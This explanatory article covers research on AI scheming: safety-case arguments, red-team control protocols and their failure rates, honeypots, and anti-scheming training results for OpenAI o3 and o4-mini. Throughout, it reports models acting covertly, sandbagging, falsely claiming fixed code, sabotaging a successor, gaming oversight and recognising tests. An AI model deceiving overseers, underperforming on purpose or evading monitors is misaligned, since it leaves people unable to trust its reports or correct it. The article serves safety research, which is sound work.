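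Shah is tenth of the paper's 16 authors. The contribution statement credits Shah, Alexander Meinke and Jérémy Scheurer with contributing "conceptually to the Scheming Inability argument", the argument that the system cannot scheme. To support it, a developer gives the model a goal and a strong incentive to scheme, then tests whether the model can work out that its overseers want something else and that it could play along with them, evade them or try to change their goals. A model that can do this only by writing its plans in plain language is still fairly easy to catch. The argument is much harder to make for a model that can disguise its plans or form them without writing anything.

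A low score on these tests may not show that a model lacks an ability, because the model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. One remedy is to train the model on examples of good performance on half of the tasks and then test it on the other half. The tasks are very similar, so the model should find it hard to feign inability after this training. But the training could hide what the model can do if the examples don't suit it. Balesni and colleagues gave the example of a model that solves physics problems best by running simulations but is trained only on exact mathematical solutions.

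For other kinds of test, a developer could argue that the model is incapable of sandbagging. That argument would be circular here, because sandbagging depends on the reasoning that these tests are meant to detect. The developer also has to consider models that can't scheme but are still dangerous, for instance because someone has secretly trained them to insert security flaws into code.

Google DeepMind has since published a safety case based on a model's inability to scheme. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, outside reviewers reported "substantive new concerns" that affected the safety case's scope and its usefulness for decisions. They also warned that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a safety case that a developer writes about its own system.

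A developer could instead argue "harm inability", meaning that even if the system schemed and nobody tried to stop it, it couldn't cause a catastrophe. The evidence would be the system's poor results on tests of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, sabotaging AI research or persuading powerful people to take extreme actions. The developer has to think of every relevant ability and make the tasks realistic enough to predict what would happen in actual use. Balesni and colleagues expected this to become harder as systems took on more complex tasks.

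The "harm control" argument is that safeguards would stop the system from doing harm even if it were both willing and able to. A "blue team" designs the safeguards, a "red team" uses the model to attack them, and a judge decides whether they worked. If they didn't, the blue team improves them and the contest continues.

Balesni and colleagues worked through a fictional case, in which an AI agent prepares training data for other models and might tamper with it. Both inability arguments fail, since the agent does well on tests of visible scheming and, when told to tamper with the data in a simulation, succeeds about half the time. The developer therefore turns to safeguards. In the final round, automated monitoring misses 1% of attacks and human reviewers fail to recognise 0.5% of the attacks it flags. Half of the attacks that get through then fail because of the agent's own mistakes:

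```
(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005) × 0.5  ≈  0.0075
```

About 0.75% of attacks succeed, which the fictional judge accepts. The figure is only meaningful if the red team is better at defeating the safeguards than the agent would be. Balesni and colleagues knew of no reliable way to show this. However, a red team can learn from failed attempts, while a real schemer would probably get caught after one. Safeguards can also weaken as human reviewers become less vigilant, and anyone who steals the model can run it without the safeguards.

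All three arguments assume the model did its best in the tests. If it was sandbagging, several estimates could be wrong at once. Suppose the true chance that the system can scheme is 100%, instead of the 50% in the invented calculation above, and the true chance that its scheming leads to disaster is 50% instead of 2%. The risk is then 5%, fifty times the original estimate.

The remaining factor is whether a system that can scheme will do so. Researchers can look for signs of scheming with "honeypots", fake opportunities to gain power or escape oversight. A model may pass these tests because it has good goals, but also because it recognises the trap or thinks the opportunity isn't worth the risk. It may also pass because it misbehaves only rarely. If a model took 1 opportunity in 10,000, a test with 1,000 honeypots would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing, yet a million real opportunities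 would lead to about 100 incidents.

A developer could also argue that its training process lacks features that have previously led to scheming, but researchers knew little about what those features were. Balesni and colleagues concluded that evidence of good goals could support a safety case but could not yet be its main basis.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives such evidence a larger role. One of its main claims is that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic also makes claims about the models' limited covert abilities and the safeguards around them, so it doesn't depend on a single kind of argument. It lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

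The 2024 sketch was not meant as a finished method. In a summary, *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni and colleagues wrote that the sketch lacked "crucial details" needed for a strong safety case and that researchers had not agreed on what evidence would be enough.

### Scheming in tests

In the safety-case paper, Balesni and colleagues described leading models as "on the verge" of being able to reason in the way scheming requires. A month later, Apollo researchers including Shah reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* that several models of that year sometimes schemed in tests. However, the prompt had given the models their goal.

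This is evidence about the first factor in the formula, whether a system can scheme. It made the scheming inability argument harder to use for those models. It doesn't show how often a model would develop a misaligned goal unprompted, so it doesn't measure how often models scheme in ordinary use.

### Training models not to act covertly

Shah also coauthored Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI. OpenAI led most of the model training and provided the infrastructure for it. Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, built training environments and connected its tools to OpenAI's systems. Connecting the tools is closest to Shah's job, but the companies' summaries don't divide the work by person.

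Training against scheming is harder to evaluate than most safety training, because a model that stops behaving badly may have stopped scheming or may have learned to hide it better, and its behaviour looks the same either way. The team therefore used deliberative alignment to try to change the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

They started with a short set of written rules that forbid covert actions and strategic deception and require the model to treat doubtful cases as violations. If the model can't complete a task within the rules, it must refuse and alert a human. It may not excuse a violation by appealing to the greater good.

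Next, the team put the model in a narrow range of situations where secretly breaking a rule would help it reach its goal, and trained it to read the rules and reason about how they applied before acting. During training, the model learned to quote the rules in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In the pump example, a model trained this way should recognise that hiding the three missing tests would be a covert action, and tell the manager about them. OpenAI hoped that a model that reasons from general principles would apply them in unfamiliar situations, while one that simply learns to avoid punishment might become more careful not to get caught.

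The team ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these independently of the training environments, using different methods. The tests ranged from software engineering to corporate work and strategic games, and covered sabotage, sandbagging and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Nobody told the models to act covertly, but the situations made doing so useful. In some tests the researchers supplied a goal, and in others the model inferred one or acted on preferences from its earlier training.

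The team counted covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They also counted how often the models wrote that they were being tested:

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training | Mentions of being tested before | Mentions of being tested after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
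| OpenAI o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions, which are only a proxy for scheming, fell about thirtyfold in both models. Apollo Research found no evidence that the models were pursuing long-term misaligned goals on their own initiative, and described their covert behaviour as mostly a reaction to the situation.

### What the training left

At a rate of 0.4%, the model still acted covertly in about 1 of every 250 runs, and some of the remaining cases were serious. In some cases the model never considered the rules, and in others it reasoned about them and acted covertly anyway. In a few very rare cases, it invented new principles or badly misrepresented the existing ones.

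The improvement was also much smaller in chats that resembled real use, in which a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. In OpenAI's tests of such chats, the training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautioned that it had measured this differently, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, and that it didn't fully understand why the reduction wasn't larger.

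The team then tested the training on a model that already had a bad goal. They first trained a version of o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, which also made it more likely to act covertly in unrelated tasks. The anti-scheming training largely suppressed the goal, but when the team probed further, they still found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it.

This experiment left out the most worrying possibility, a model that realises it is in training and plays along to protect its goal. In October 2026, Apollo reported that another model, GLM-5.3, sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its future behaviour. That is different from resisting training, but a model would need to reason this way to resist deliberately.

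Later training can also weaken the effect. When the team gave the trained o4-mini further training in skills such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. A developer would therefore need to repeat the tests after any later training.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In one test, the researchers asked o3 to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging, and told it that the developers would not release the model if they discovered the sandbagging. Sometimes o3 graded the transcript honestly only because it had correctly guessed that it was being tested. An evaluation based only on the grade would have counted this as good behaviour.

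The team edited o3's chain of thought to check whether such guesses affected what it did. Covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about being tested and less common when they added it. Both models mentioned tests more often after the anti-scheming training, so part of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

The published rates put a rough limit on how much of the fall in covert actions the written mentions could explain. If every o3 run with such a mention after training would otherwise have contained a covert action, the final rate would be 4.9% instead of 0.4%, still well below the original 13%. For o4-mini, the same assumption gives 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training. Most of the fall in o3, and at least some of it in o4-mini, must have another cause.

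However, a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so a count of written mentions would miss those cases. The chain of thought can also be hard to interpret because it sometimes runs to many pages, uses words in unusual ways, or gives no clear reason for the model's choice.

Other kinds of training can also increase evaluation awareness. In a separate OpenAI training run meant only to improve a model's abilities, mentions of being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Apollo concluded that the anti-scheming method "as-studied is not sufficient for future models". OpenAI wrote that the field was unprepared for models that recognise tests and training and whose reasoning nobody can read.

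Apollo Research made the science of scheming its main research priority in May 2026, and by then it expected scheming to get worse. It had found that models can start to reason extensively about oversight during ordinary training, and that they appear more aligned when they do. It warned that with enough training, models may settle on "oversight gaming", which means doing whatever their overseers seem to be checking for.

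Evidence from the end of 2026 supports the same conclusion. UK AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses how easily monitors can catch a misbehaving system, which often depends on reading its reasoning. The institute wrote that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and that recent incidents, including one during its own testing, show that they sometimes don't. The accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reports that many of the properties that make systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

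Frequent evaluation awareness doesn't by itself show that a model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. In other tests of whether Claude models would undermine safety research, the UK AI Security Institute could not rule out such a difference. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

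Those figures come from a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, in which cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic had said little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Apollo and OpenAI were able to establish the direction of the effect in o3 because its written reasoning sometimes mentioned that it might be being tested, and the researchers could edit that text.
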